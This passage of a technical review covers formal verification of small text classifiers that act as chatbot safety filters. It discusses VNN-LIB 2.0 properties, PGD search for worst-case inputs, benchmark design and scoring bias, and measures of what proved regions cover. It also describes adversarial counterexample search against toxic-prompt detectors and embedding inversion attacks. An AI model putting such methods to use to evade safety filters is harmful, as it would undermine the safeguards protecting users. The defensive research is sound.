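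*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each file means. Users writing a property can declare several networks, several inputs and outputs for each, and values inside a network. Each input and output has a number type, such as `float32`, so the file specifies whether the property concerns computer arithmetic of a given precision.

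The meaning of a VNN-LIB file was hard to define because ONNX has no formal definition and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues solved this by listing the minimum that a network format must supply, including its number types and the function each network computes. VNN-LIB depends only on that list, so a new release of ONNX doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB. The verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file and should report an error if two networks in one problem use different versions.

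All the benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with properties in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers could handle most of them and fell back on version 1.0 for anything they did not recognise. The organisers hope to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

safeNLP's properties need none of the new features beyond the stricter syntax. Other properties of text filters could use them. One is that a small change to the input should not flip a confident decision, wherever the input lies in a region. This involves two runs of the same classifier. Version 2.0 can express it with a second declaration marked `equal-to`, which tells the verifier that both declarations refer to the same file. For the two-coordinate example, after a line giving the version, the property would be:

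```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Z float32 [1,2]))

; X lies in the box
(assert (and (<= 1.4142 X[0,0]) (<= X[0,0] 5.7276)))
(assert (and (<= -0.0708 X[0,1]) (<= X[0,1] 0.1415)))

; V differs from X by at most 0.05 in each coordinate
(assert (and (<= (- X[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.05) (<= (- V[0,0] X[0,0]) 0.05)))
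(assert (and (<= (- X[0,1] V[0,1]) 0.05) (<= (- V[0,1] X[0,1]) 0.05)))

; f is confident about X, but g does not give V the same class
(assert (>= (- Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) 1.0))
(assert (<= Z[0,0] Z[0,1]))
```

Without the required lead of 1.0, the property would fail for any classifier whose decision boundary crosses the box, because two vectors on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. A similar pair of declarations could express Welbl and colleagues' requirement that deleting words must not raise a network's confidence, since this requirement also compares two runs.

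If a developer retrains a filter or stores its weights with less precision, the old and new networks have the same structure but different weights. Version 2.0 marks this case with `isomorphic-to`, and a property could require both networks to give the same class throughout every region. If a chatbot has one filter for medical questions and another for questions about its identity, a property could cover both, for example by requiring that at least one of them flags every vector in a region.

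The option to constrain values inside a network could matter most for text. A builder could export the encoder, the reduction and the classifier as one network that takes words as input, and place the box on the 30 numbers that the reduction passes to the classifier. A counterexample would then have to be an input that produces a vector in the box. If the file declares the input as whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, a person could read the counterexample, and vectors that match no sentence would be excluded. But the verifier would have to analyze the encoder, which Casadio and colleagues left out because of its size.

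## Training the networks and setting the difficulty

Each instance pairs a box with a network, and the network affects the difficulty as much as the box does. Casadio and colleagues trained their small classifier in several ways and ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on the resulting networks. Marabou verified between 11% and 45% of the boxes around word variants from R-U-A-Robot, depending on the training. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test sentences varied by less than 2.5 percentage points.

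Ordinary training gives the poorer results because it teaches the network to classify the training sentences correctly but doesn't constrain its output in the space around them. For the ordinarily trained R-U-A-Robot network, Marabou proved at most 11.7% of any set of semantic regions. For the medical network, it proved 62% to 67%.

Many of the unproved R-U-A-Robot regions probably contain real mistakes. The ordinary network recognised 91.3% of the positive test questions but only 71.9% of their variants. If each of a region's 16 variants had an independent 28% chance of being missed, only about one region in 200 would have no misclassified variants. Errors cluster, so the true share of error-free regions must be higher, but a builder could still find counterexamples in many of the unproved regions by running the variants through the network.

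### Searching a box for the worst vector

To make a network robust on a region, the trainer looks for the vector in the region that the network handles worst, and adjusts the weights to classify it correctly. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss $L$, a number that rises as the right class's lead shrinks. Starting from a vector $x$ in a box with lower bounds $l$ and upper bounds $u$, it repeats

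$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}(x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L),\ l,\ u).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the effect of each coordinate on the loss. PGD keeps only the signs, moves each coordinate by its step size in the direction that raises the loss, and then clips the result, replacing any coordinate outside the box with the nearest bound. Standard PGD uses the same step size for every coordinate. The sides of a semantic region can differ greatly in length, so Casadio and colleagues make $\alpha$ a list of step sizes, one for each coordinate.

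Suppose a box has two coordinates, $x_0$ from 0.10 to 0.14 and $x_1$ from −0.32 to −0.25, and the correct class leads by $2.6 - 10x_0 + 4x_1$. At $x = (0.13, -0.30)$ the lead is 0.1, so the network classifies this point correctly. Raising $x_0$ or lowering $x_1$ shrinks the lead, so the signs of the step are $(+1, -1)$. With a step size of half a side in each coordinate, $\alpha = (0.02, 0.035)$, the vector moves to $(0.15, -0.335)$. Both coordinates are now outside the box, and clipping returns them to $(0.14, -0.32)$. The lead there is −0.08, so this point is a counterexample, found in one step.

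A real network's gradient changes from place to place, so PGD takes many steps and can still miss the worst vector. This means it can refute a property but can't prove one. Verifiers also use PGD to search for counterexamples. SuperSimple, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, runs PGD first and attempts a proof only if PGD finds no counterexample. Training against PGD therefore tends to remove the counterexamples that verifiers find with the least computation.

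### Does meaning help, or just more data?

Casadio and colleagues compared four kinds of training. Ordinary training uses the original sentences, and data augmentation adds the variants of the positive sentences. The other two run PGD, one inside ε-cubes with ε = 0.05 and the other inside semantic regions. The tables give accuracy on the original test sentences and the share of regions that Marabou proved.

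| R-U-A-Robot training | Test accuracy | Word regions proved | Letter regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| Letter variants added | 93.2% | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| Word variants added | 94.6% | 11.3% | 3.9% |
| PGD in ε-cubes | 92.2% | 41.9% | 22.0% |
| PGD in letter regions | 92.5% | 41.9% | 30.4% |
| PGD in word regions | 92.4% | 45.1% | 25.8% |

| Medical training | Test accuracy | Letter regions proved | Polyjuice regions proved |
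|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Letter variants added | 93.5% | 37.1% | 49.7% |
| Polyjuice variants added | 93.2% | 39.0% | 38.2% |
| PGD in ε-cubes | 95.0% | 79.3% | 66.2% |
| PGD in letter regions | 95.1% | 77.6% | 76.6% |
| PGD in Polyjuice regions | 93.5% | 81.9% | 82.2% |

Extra data does not explain the gains, because adding variants sharply lowered the medical results and barely changed those for R-U-A-Robot. Adding letter variants slightly raised verifiability on both kinds of R-U-A-Robot region, although Casadio and colleagues write that augmentation decreases it. Training on the added variants, like training on the original sentences, leaves the network unconstrained in the space between these examples.

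They conclude that the knowledge of meaning built into the regions matters most. Yet the ε-cubes, which contain no such knowledge, produced most of the improvement in several columns. On R-U-A-Robot word regions, PGD in ε-cubes gained 30 points over ordinary training, and PGD in the word regions gained 33. On letter regions, the gains were 17 and 26 points, respectively. The clearest evidence for semantic regions comes from the medical Polyjuice regions, where PGD in ε-cubes gained 5 points and PGD in the matching regions gained 21.

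Even that difference may be partly due to size. The Polyjuice regions have on average about 200 times the volume of the ε-cubes. In 30 dimensions, sides only 19% longer produce this ratio, but the network still trained on larger boxes. A control could assign each region's side lengths to random coordinates, which would preserve the volume but remove the link with meaning. Without such a control, the results show only that searching for worst cases helps, and that matching the training regions to the verified ones often helps further.

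The choice of verifier can also change which network appears to do better. On the medical Polyjuice regions, the incomplete verifier ERAN gave a verification rate of 59.8% for the network trained in ε-cubes and 57.4% for the one trained in Polyjuice regions. With Marabou, the rate was 16 points higher for the network trained in Polyjuice regions.

All these figures come from regions that the matching networks trained on. That is acceptable for comparing verifiers, but evaluating a training method requires regions around sentences outside the network's training data.

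### When training makes the filter worse

Test accuracy can hide a change in the kind of mistakes a network makes. In their later experiments, Casadio and colleagues trained on joint regions that combined letter, word and Vicuna variants. With the small encoder, recall on the R-U-A-Robot test set rose from 91.3% to 98.6%, while precision fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. The network must therefore have wrongly flagged about 17% of the negative queries, up from 4%.

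This is a milder form of the drift towards answering "positive" that occurred with the large encoder. Precision on the medical dataset fell only from 95.2% to 93.4%, so the size of the loss depends on the dataset. A builder can limit the loss by setting a minimum precision and rejecting any network below it, however many regions a verifier proves.

### Where the hard instances are

A benchmark can be useless if its regions are too large or too small. With networks PGD-trained on boxes around whole clusters of sentences, ERAN proved at most 1.3% of the large R-U-A-Robot regions and 6% of the large medical ones. With networks trained on matching ε-cubes (ε = 0.005), it proved 98.2% of the R-U-A-Robot cubes and 99.6% of the medical ones. Nearly every tool would get the same score on cubes this small, and the large regions may be too hard for all of them.

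An instance is usually hard when the correct class's smallest lead over any other class, across all inputs in the region, is close to zero. If that lead is far below zero, PGD is likely to find a counterexample quickly, and if it is far above zero, even loose bounds prove the property. Benchmark builders can adjust the difficulty through training, region size and network size, which all change the smallest lead or how loose the bounds are.

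Even a small network can be hard to verify. *SoundnessBench* (2024) reports that its small networks, trained to have counterexamples in known places, are already difficult for current verifiers. Difficulty also depends on the time limit. The budgets that Ladner and colleagues list work out to an average of 20 seconds for each of safeNLP's 1,080 instances and six minutes for each of the 60 instances of Challenging Certified Training.

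### Varying one factor at a time, or several

*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) presents GDVB, a generator that takes a seed problem and produces related problems that differ in ways known to affect verifiers. The LESS Lab, the research group behind GDVB, counts nine such factors. Testing every combination is impractical, since nine factors with three levels each give $3^9 = 19{,}683$ problems. GDVB therefore uses combinatorial interaction testing, a software-testing method that selects a smaller set that still covers combinations of a few factors. For example, 27 problems are enough to include every pair of levels.

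*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) used GDVB to create problems for evaluating a verifier called VeriStable. The problems had to require a real search, so the paper combined 38 networks with 16 properties whose regions had different centres and radii, giving 608 problems.

A design like this can show why two verifiers differ. One may do better on wide regions and the other on large networks, which a single total would hide. Adding another level of large networks would still shift the total in favour of the tool that handles them best. Changing the architecture also requires a new network, whose decisions may differ from the seed's. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) argues that making benchmarks by retraining or distilling networks takes a lot of computation and often leaves the correct verdicts unknown.

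### Making the same function harder to verify

That paper's own tool, ReluSplitter, replaces stable neurons, whose ReLU inputs never change sign within the region, with a structure that contains unstable ones. The new network gives the same output for every input, so the correct verdict stays the same, at least in exact arithmetic.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any numbers $z$ and $t$,

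$$z = t + \text{ReLU}(z-t) - \text{ReLU}(t-z).$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ each lie between 1 and 3. One neuron computes $x+y$, another computes $y$, and the output is the first minus twice the second. Both neurons are stable, so linear bounds reduce the output to $x-y$ and find its exact maximum of 2. Replacing $x+y$ using the identity with $t=4$ adds two ReLUs whose inputs range from −2 to 2, so the verifier has to enclose each between straight lines. At $x=3$, $y=1$, the first ReLU equals 0, but its upper line allows 1, which raises the bound on the output to 3. The output still never exceeds 2.5, but the verifier now has to split a neuron to prove it.

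*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark that Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built with this tool. They took seed instances from four older benchmarks, ACAS Xu and three based on images, and gave the altered versions three times the seeds' time limit. Comparing a verifier's results on each seed and its altered version shows how much the extra unstable neurons worsen its results.

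The resulting ranking measures how well verifiers handle the added structure. A verifier that recognises this structure could remove it, and one that splits the input region instead of individual neurons may be less affected by it. These advantages may not carry over to networks that are hard to verify for other reasons. The instances are also closely related. Ladner and colleagues list 120 in the 2026 version but only 20 specifications, so one property that suits a verifier can give it several wins.

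### Choosing which instances to keep

Builders can also generate many instances and publish only some of them. The competition's ViT benchmark, which uses image classifiers called vision transformers, filters out easy instances. The 2026 Challenging Certified Training benchmark samples instances by solving time. Both methods keep the competition from spending most of its computing time on problems that every tool solves immediately, but they can change the ranking in different ways.

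The competition's scoring increases the effect of a filter. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tool that does best on a benchmark gets 100 points, and the others score in proportion. In an invented pool of 100 instances, verifiers A and B both settle 60, only A settles 20, only B settles 10, and neither settles the last 10. A simple baseline tool settles 50 of the shared 60. Ignoring penalties for wrong answers, the scores depend on the filter as follows.

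| Instances kept | Settled by A | Settled by B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 70 | 100 | 87.5 |
| The 50 that the baseline does not settle | 30 | 20 | 100 | 66.7 |
| The 20 that A does not settle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| The 80 that A settles | 80 | 60 | 100 | 75 |

Dropping the instances that the baseline solves keeps the ranking and widens the gap. If the instances that A solves are dropped instead, the ranking reverses, because A has no successes left. Keeping only the instances that A solves guarantees A a perfect result, even if the filter was meant only to check that the instances are solvable. Competitors who filter with their own tool can therefore unintentionally improve or worsen its results.

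For its evaluation of VeriStable, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* reports running two rival verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, on all 608 problems for up to 200 seconds each, and arriving at 90 harder ones. To the extent that "harder" meant harder for those two tools, the selection put them at a disadvantage against VeriStable.

Using a baseline to filter out easy instances can also bias a benchmark. SuperSimple could serve as the filter, since one of its purposes is to expose benchmarks that have become too easy. But Ladner and colleagues note that it gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN also uses. The filter would therefore leave only the instances on which that library's simpler bounds fail. Using several baselines with different methods, and dropping only the instances that all of them settle, would reduce the bias.

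Sampling by solving time keeps some easy instances but gives the hard ones more weight. In another invented pool, a pilot run sorts the instances into three groups.

| Solving time in the pilot | Share of the pool | Settled by A | Settled by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Medium | 8% | 50% | 60% |
| Long | 2% | 10% | 20% |

In a random sample of 60 instances, A would settle about 56 and B about 54. With 20 instances from each group, A would settle about 32 and B about 35. A does better on the overall pool, but B does better on the difficult instances, which matter more to someone developing verifiers. If the builder publishes each group's share of the pool, anyone can recover the overall rates, which are 93.3% for A and 90.7% for B. The pilot times also come from particular tools, so a builder should combine times from several tools and put instances that none of them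 settled in a separate group.

### A proposed factor grid for text

Casadio and colleagues have applied one of these methods, training on regions, to text, and they also varied the encoder, the variants and the region size. GDVB and ReluSplitter have no comparable text benchmark. The smallest network in the 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark has about 13,000 parameters, three times as many as safeNLP's network, so safeNLP was not among the benchmark's seeds.

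The proposed grid below varies four factors with three levels each. All combinations would require 81 settings, but these nine include every pair of levels from any two factors.

| Setting | Training | Hidden neurons | Kind of variant | Variants per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 32 | Letter | 4 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 128 | Word | 8 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 512 | Rewrite | 16 |
| 4 | ε-cubes | 32 | Word | 16 |
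| 5 | ε-cubes | 128 | Rewrite | 4 |
| 6 | ε-cubes | 512 | Letter | 8 |
| 7 | Semantic regions | 32 | Rewrite | 8 |
| 8 | Semantic regions | 128 | Letter | 16 |
| 9 | Semantic regions | 512 | Word | 4 |

The builder would use the same 40 questions in every setting and keep them out of training. Each larger box would include the four variants from the small box for the same question and kind of variant, plus additional ones, so adding variants can only enlarge a box. Box size then changes without arbitrary scaling, and every box still contains the sentences that define it. With a limit of 60 seconds per instance, the 360 instances fit the competition's cap of six hours per benchmark.

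The builder would run all the variants through each network before verification and report separately the instances that this test alone refutes. The builder would also publish each network's precision and every instance that a filter removed, with the tool and time limit the filter used.

Nine settings can estimate each factor's average effect, but they can't reliably show how factors combine. For example, if rewrites are hard only for large networks, the difficulty may look like the effect of something else. The full grid avoids that problem and requires no more trained networks, because the last two factors change only the boxes. Its 3,240 instances would take up to 54 hours per verifier at the same time limit, which is too long for the competition but feasible for a separate study.

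## Measuring what a proved region says about real sentences

Tiny regions are easy to prove, but they may contain no sentences other than the ones they were built from. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures this exactly for single words in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The closest two tokens have vectors that differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, and the median token's nearest neighbour is 0.106 away. The proofs allow each coordinate to change by only 0.001 or 0.002, so the cube around each token contains no other token, and a region made of these cubes contains only the original text. The paper acknowledges this, and its proofs are meant for attackers who can alter the vectors directly.

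Nobody can count exactly how many whole sentences a proved region contains, because there is no finite list of them to check. Casadio and colleagues therefore use samples to estimate what the regions contain, and report the results beside the proof rate.

### The three measures

Take regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$, where $S_i$ is supposed to have class $c_i$. Let $\text{proved}(N, S_i, c_i)$ be 1 if the verifier proves that the network $N$ assigns $c_i$ to every vector in $S_i$, and 0 if it refutes the property or leaves it undecided. Verifiability is the share of regions proved:

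$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \text{proved}(N, S_i, c_i)$$

Generalisability is the share of new sentences of the right class that fall inside the regions. If $V$ is the set of their embeddings, it equals

$$\frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}.$$

A sentence that lies in two regions counts once. Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of another class. With $W$ as the embeddings of the other-class sentences tried, it is

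$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbb{1}[W \cap S_i \neq \emptyset],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the region contains such a sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Casadio and colleagues also report false positives, the share of $W$ that lies in at least one region.

The last two formulas don't include the network, so their results depend on whether the builder counts all the regions or only the proved ones. Suppose a builder draws a region around each of ten ways of asking whether a chatbot is a robot, then tests the regions with 50 new phrasings of the question and 40 sentences about other things.

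| Region | Verdict | New phrasings inside | Other-class sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Proved | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Proved | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Proved | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Proved | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Proved | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Undecided | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | Undecided | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | Refuted | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | Refuted | 4 | 0 |

Six of the ten regions are proved, so verifiability is 60%. The third column adds up to 32, but this includes two phrasings twice, one in regions 1 and 2 and the other in regions 7 and 9. That leaves 30 different phrasings out of 50, so generalisability over all the regions is also 60%. The proved regions contain only 9 of the 50 phrasings, or 18%, because the regions that hold the most sentences tend to be the hardest to prove.

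The embedding error is 3/10 over all regions and 1/6 over the proved ones. In region 4, the verifier has proved that the network misclassifies the sentence from the other class.

Generalisability over the proved regions estimates how many future questions will have an answer that was proved in advance. Casadio and colleagues suggest using the proved regions alongside the classifier as a combined filter. This would tell the developer which answers a proof covers, but it wouldn't catch any additional questions, because the classifier already flags everything in a region proved positive.

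### The trade-off as regions grow

To measure generalisability, Casadio and colleagues generated new variants of the positive sentences with the letter and word rules, adding Polyjuice for the medical data. They describe applying each rule four times per sentence, which implies 48 variants per medical sentence. But the medical total of 11,209 works out to about 11 per sentence, so the procedure must have differed somewhere.

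The table gives the results for ordinarily trained networks. Generalisability here counts every region, proved or not.

| Data and regions | Generalisability | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | Not reported |
| R-U-A-Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| R-U-A-Robot, word regions | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
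| R-U-A-Robot, one large shrunken box | 50.91% | 0.00% | Not reported |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | Not reported |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical, Polyjuice regions | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |
| Medical, one large shrunken box | 37.13% | 0.00% | Not reported |

On the medical data, ERAN proved nearly all the small cubes, but the 989 cubes together contained only 10 of the 11,209 new variants. Making the cubes ten times wider brought in 3,194 variants and reduced ERAN's proof rate to 5%. Casadio and colleagues call this the verifiability-generalisability trade-off and argue that language benchmarks should always report both figures.

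Two cube sizes are enough to show that the trade-off exists, but not to find the best compromise. A value such as ε = 0.02 might have kept a useful share of both. How severe the trade-off is also depends on the verifier and the training. Marabou proved 38% of the larger medical cubes, compared with 5% for ERAN, and PGD training in those cubes raised Marabou's rate to 63%. For R-U-A-Robot, the same training raised Marabou's rate from 2% to 18%.

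Casadio and colleagues write that the "verified" boxes contain up to 47.67% of the new sentences. That figure includes all the word regions, but Marabou proved fewer than one in eight of them for this network. The shrunken box contains an even larger share of the new sentences, although the verifier proved nothing about it.

### Separating size from shape

Semantic regions do better than cubes on both measures, which could be because their size happens to suit these networks or because their shape follows the sentences. Casadio and colleagues compare volumes and conclude that shape matters as well as size. The word regions are slightly larger on average than the cubes with ε = 0.05 ($1.28 \times 10^{-30}$ against $1.00 \times 10^{-30}$), yet Marabou proved more of them and they contained more new sentences.

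They add that the shrunken box has a volume 19 orders of magnitude greater than a word region's but contains only three percentage points more of the sentences. With 30 coordinates, that difference in volume corresponds to sides only about 4.6 times as long.

A more serious problem is that a few large boxes can dominate an average volume. The cubes all have the same volume, but the word regions vary, and a single box with sides of 0.13 would account for their entire published total of $3.7 \times 10^{-27}$. The typical word region could therefore be much smaller than a cube, which has sides of 0.1, and its higher proof rate could come from its size after all. In that case, containing more sentences in less space would be even better evidence for the shape, provided the sentences were really new.

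The medical results separate the two effects a little better. Polyjuice regions contained 3,222 of the new variants, only 28 more than the cubes, despite having 200 times the average volume, but Marabou's proof rate was 24 points higher for them. A cleaner experiment would pair each semantic region with a cube of equal volume centred on the original sentence. With 30 coordinates, the cube for a region of volume $v$ needs $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}v^{1/30}$. Any difference within a pair would then come from the shape and position of the boxes.

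### Results by encoder and dataset

The later experiments use joint regions that combine letter, word and Vicuna variants. Casadio and colleagues compare Sentence-BERT, the small encoder used so far, with two versions of Sentence-GPT that have 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The verifier is Marabou throughout.

| Encoder and training | R-U-A-Robot: verifiability | R-U-A-Robot: generalisability | R-U-A-Robot: regions with an embedding error | Medical: verifiability | Medical: generalisability |
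|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1 | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Sentence-BERT, PGD in regions | 15.9% | 19.0% | 1 | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| Sentence-BERT, PGD in filtered regions | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| Sentence-GPT 1.3B, ordinary | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| Sentence-GPT 1.3B, PGD in regions | 11.3% | 12.8% | 2 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Sentence-GPT 2.7B, ordinary | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 | 13.4% | 16.0% |
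| Sentence-GPT 2.7B, PGD in regions | 11.6% | 13.5% | 1 | 24.9% | 25.5% |

No medical region had an embedding error. Sentence-BERT gave the best results on both datasets, although it is far smaller than the other encoders. Casadio and colleagues connect this with volume, since the Sentence-GPT regions are 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger. But volumes from different encoders aren't comparable without a common scale. If an encoder multiplied all its output values by 60, every region's volume would grow by 53 orders of magnitude, but each region would still contain the same sentences. Comparing the width of a region with the typical distance between unrelated sentences would be more informative.

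Generalisability now changes with the network even when the regions stay the same, so these figures must count only the proved regions. That makes them more relevant than the earlier ones, but in every row generalisability is within about three points of verifiability. This seems to be because the "new" sentences are the ones used to build the regions. Casadio and colleagues count 44,013 test sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 15,530 for the medical data, which are exactly the numbers of variants they had generated for the boxes. Each variant lies in its own box by construction, so proving 70% of the boxes automatically covers about 70% of the variants.

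The filtered regions fit the same explanation. The similarity filter discarded 13% of the R-U-A-Robot variants and 4% of the medical ones, and the ratio of generalisability to verifiability fell by 17% for R-U-A-Robot and 3% for medical. Drops of roughly this size would occur if the discarded variants stayed in the test set but lay outside the smaller boxes. Casadio and colleagues present the change as a sign that filtering narrows the gap between the two measures. Unless the matching totals are a coincidence, the 70.6% for medical queries mostly repeats the proof rate and doesn't estimate how many unseen medical questions the proofs cover.

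### How many new sentences a box should catch

Some of the freshly generated variants in the earlier test were probably not new either. The word regions contain one variant from each of six word rules, and the test applied the same rules to the same sentences. The negation rule has only one possible result for a question with one verb, so "Are you not a robot?" would already be in the region and could appear four times in the test. If the rules for negation, tense and number each have one result, 12 of the 44 test variants described for each question lie in its word region by construction. This could account for much of word regions' nine-point lead over cubes.

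A simple calculation shows what to expect from variants that really are new. If a box encloses $n$ sentences from a generator, another sentence from the same generator has a chance of about $2/(n+1)$ of setting a new minimum or maximum in any given coordinate. For a joint region with 17 sentences, this is 1/9. If the 30 coordinates varied independently, the new sentence would stay within all the bounds with a probability of only

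$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{30} \approx 3\%.$$

The coordinates of real variants are somewhat correlated, which raises the figure, and a sentence can also land in a neighbouring question's box. But the calculation suggests that 16 variants are far too few. Under the same assumptions, a box would have to be built from about 400 sentences to contain 86% of new ones, and a box that large may be much harder to verify.

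Kezins and colleagues ran a stricter test on classifiers that detect toxic prompts. They built their regions from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested them on 100 others. A single box contained 83% of the unseen prompts for the GPT-2 classifier but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the low figure to the way the larger model spreads its representations of harm, but the number of coordinates may explain much of it. If a new prompt has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the box in each coordinate, up to 83% of new prompts could fall outside it across Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 coordinates. The same calculation gives at most about 16% for the standard GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates.

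Even new variants from a generator are less varied than what users write. For R-U-A-Robot, a builder could test the regions on the 370 queries that Gros and colleagues collected from crowdworkers, since those queries weren't used to build the regions. Another option is to build the boxes from letter and word variants and test them only on rewrites. In both cases, people need to check the labels first.

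### Which sentences of the other class to try

Embedding error has the opposite weakness. A count of zero may mean that the regions contain no sentences of the other class, or that nobody tested the ones that fall inside. Casadio and colleagues tested 12,709 variants of non-medical queries and found no errors in the medical regions. But those queries came from random parts of Reddit, and most are probably nothing like a medical question. "Can my laptop catch a virus from a USB stick?" would be a harder test. The R-U-A-Robot negatives include sentences chosen to resemble the positives, and one of the negatives found in its regions was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" Casadio and colleagues suggest that only this dataset had errors because its labels are noisier, but the choice of negative sentences could explain it just as well.

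The published rate of at most 0.09% also uses the wrong denominator. It divides the three faulty regions, all of which were proved, by all 3,400 regions. Dividing by the roughly 740 regions that Marabou proved gives 0.4%. For the ordinary network, the rate is one in 87, or 1.1%. The two Sentence-GPT networks with no errors had only about a dozen proved regions each, so there was little chance of finding any.

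Counting only proved regions also hides other faults. If a box contains a wrong-class sentence that the network classifies correctly, the box can't be proved and drops out of the count. To judge the boxes themselves, a builder has to count the wrong-class sentences in all of them.

Large boxes can contain many sentences that don't belong in them. Kezins and colleagues report a precision of 56% for the single GPT-2 box, defining precision as the share of benign prompts that the box excludes. By that definition, the box contained 44 of the 100 benign test prompts. If they used the standard formula for precision instead, it contained about 65.

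*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers a way to look for this problem before drawing any region. For each text $x$, the builder lists some edits that preserve the meaning and some that change it, such as negating a statement or replacing a name. With $E$ as the encoder, the certificate computes

$$\Delta^2(x) = \min_{x' \in G_{\text{sig}}} \|E(x')-E(x)\|^2 - \max_{x' \in G_{\text{inv}}} \|E(x')-E(x)\|^2,$$

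where $G_{\text{sig}}$ contains the edits that change the meaning and $G_{\text{inv}}$ those that preserve it. Suppose a typing error moves "Are you a robot?" by 0.4, while changing "robot" to "chump" moves it by 0.3. The gap is $0.09 - 0.16 = -0.07$, so any ball around the question that includes the typing error also includes the insult.

A positive gap means that some ball separates the listed edits. It doesn't guarantee that a box will, because a box's corners can be much farther from the original than any of the variants. The result covers only the edits on the lists, and adding more edits can only reduce the gap.

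### Whether a counterexample corresponds to a sentence

A refuted region may contain a real question that the filter misses. It may instead contain a sentence of another class that the filter classifies correctly, or its only counterexamples may be vectors that no sentence produces. The verdict is "sat" in all three cases, so a low proof rate can make a filter look worse than it is.

The last case is common in large boxes. The classifiers that Kezins and colleagues verify end in a weighted sum, so the vector with the lowest score takes the worse bound in every coordinate. Each bound comes from a real prompt, but the bounds may come from hundreds of different prompts, and there may be no prompt near that vector.

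Kezins and colleagues also tried a measure that gives less weight to such corners. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the toxic prompts and computed the probability that a vector drawn from it would score above the threshold. For one Gaussian whose scores have mean $\mu_z$ and standard deviation $\sigma_z$, and a threshold $t$ on the same scale, this is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\right),$$

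where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They report certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. With the threshold lowered far enough to catch every toxic prompt in the evaluation set, BERT reached 100%, though a lower threshold also flags more harmless text. These certificates are more informative than "sat" for every box, but they are only as good as the fit. A Gaussian also assigns probability to vectors that no prompt produces.

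A builder can first interpret a counterexample by finding the nearest real text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) does this for altered word vectors by replacing each with the closest token in the vocabulary. The closest token was often the original one, even though the vectors had changed substantially. If this replacement returns the original sentence, the counterexample gives no evidence that the filter fails on text.

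Privacy researchers study a more ambitious search, in which someone who steals an embedding tries to recover the text behind it. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) explains that this takes a trained model, because the encoder pools information from many words and different texts can have the same embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction study, tests one such model, Vec2Text, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text and on embeddings with added noise. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes an attack that repeatedly proposes a text, embeds it and refines the proposal, without needing access to the encoder's internal workings.

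The privacy attacks seem to conflict with Kezins and colleagues' view that nobody can turn a counterexample back into a prompt, but they start from vectors that a text actually produced. A verifier's counterexample may not come from any text, in which case an attack can at best find a sentence whose vector is nearby.

For safeNLP there is the further difficulty that the counterexample has 30 coordinates and the encoder's output has 384. One solution is to keep the original sentence's values in the discarded directions. If $x_0$ is the original embedding, $z_0$ its reduced form, $z^*$ the counterexample and $P$ the matrix of PCA directions, the search can aim for

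$$x^* = x_0 + P(z^* - z_0),$$

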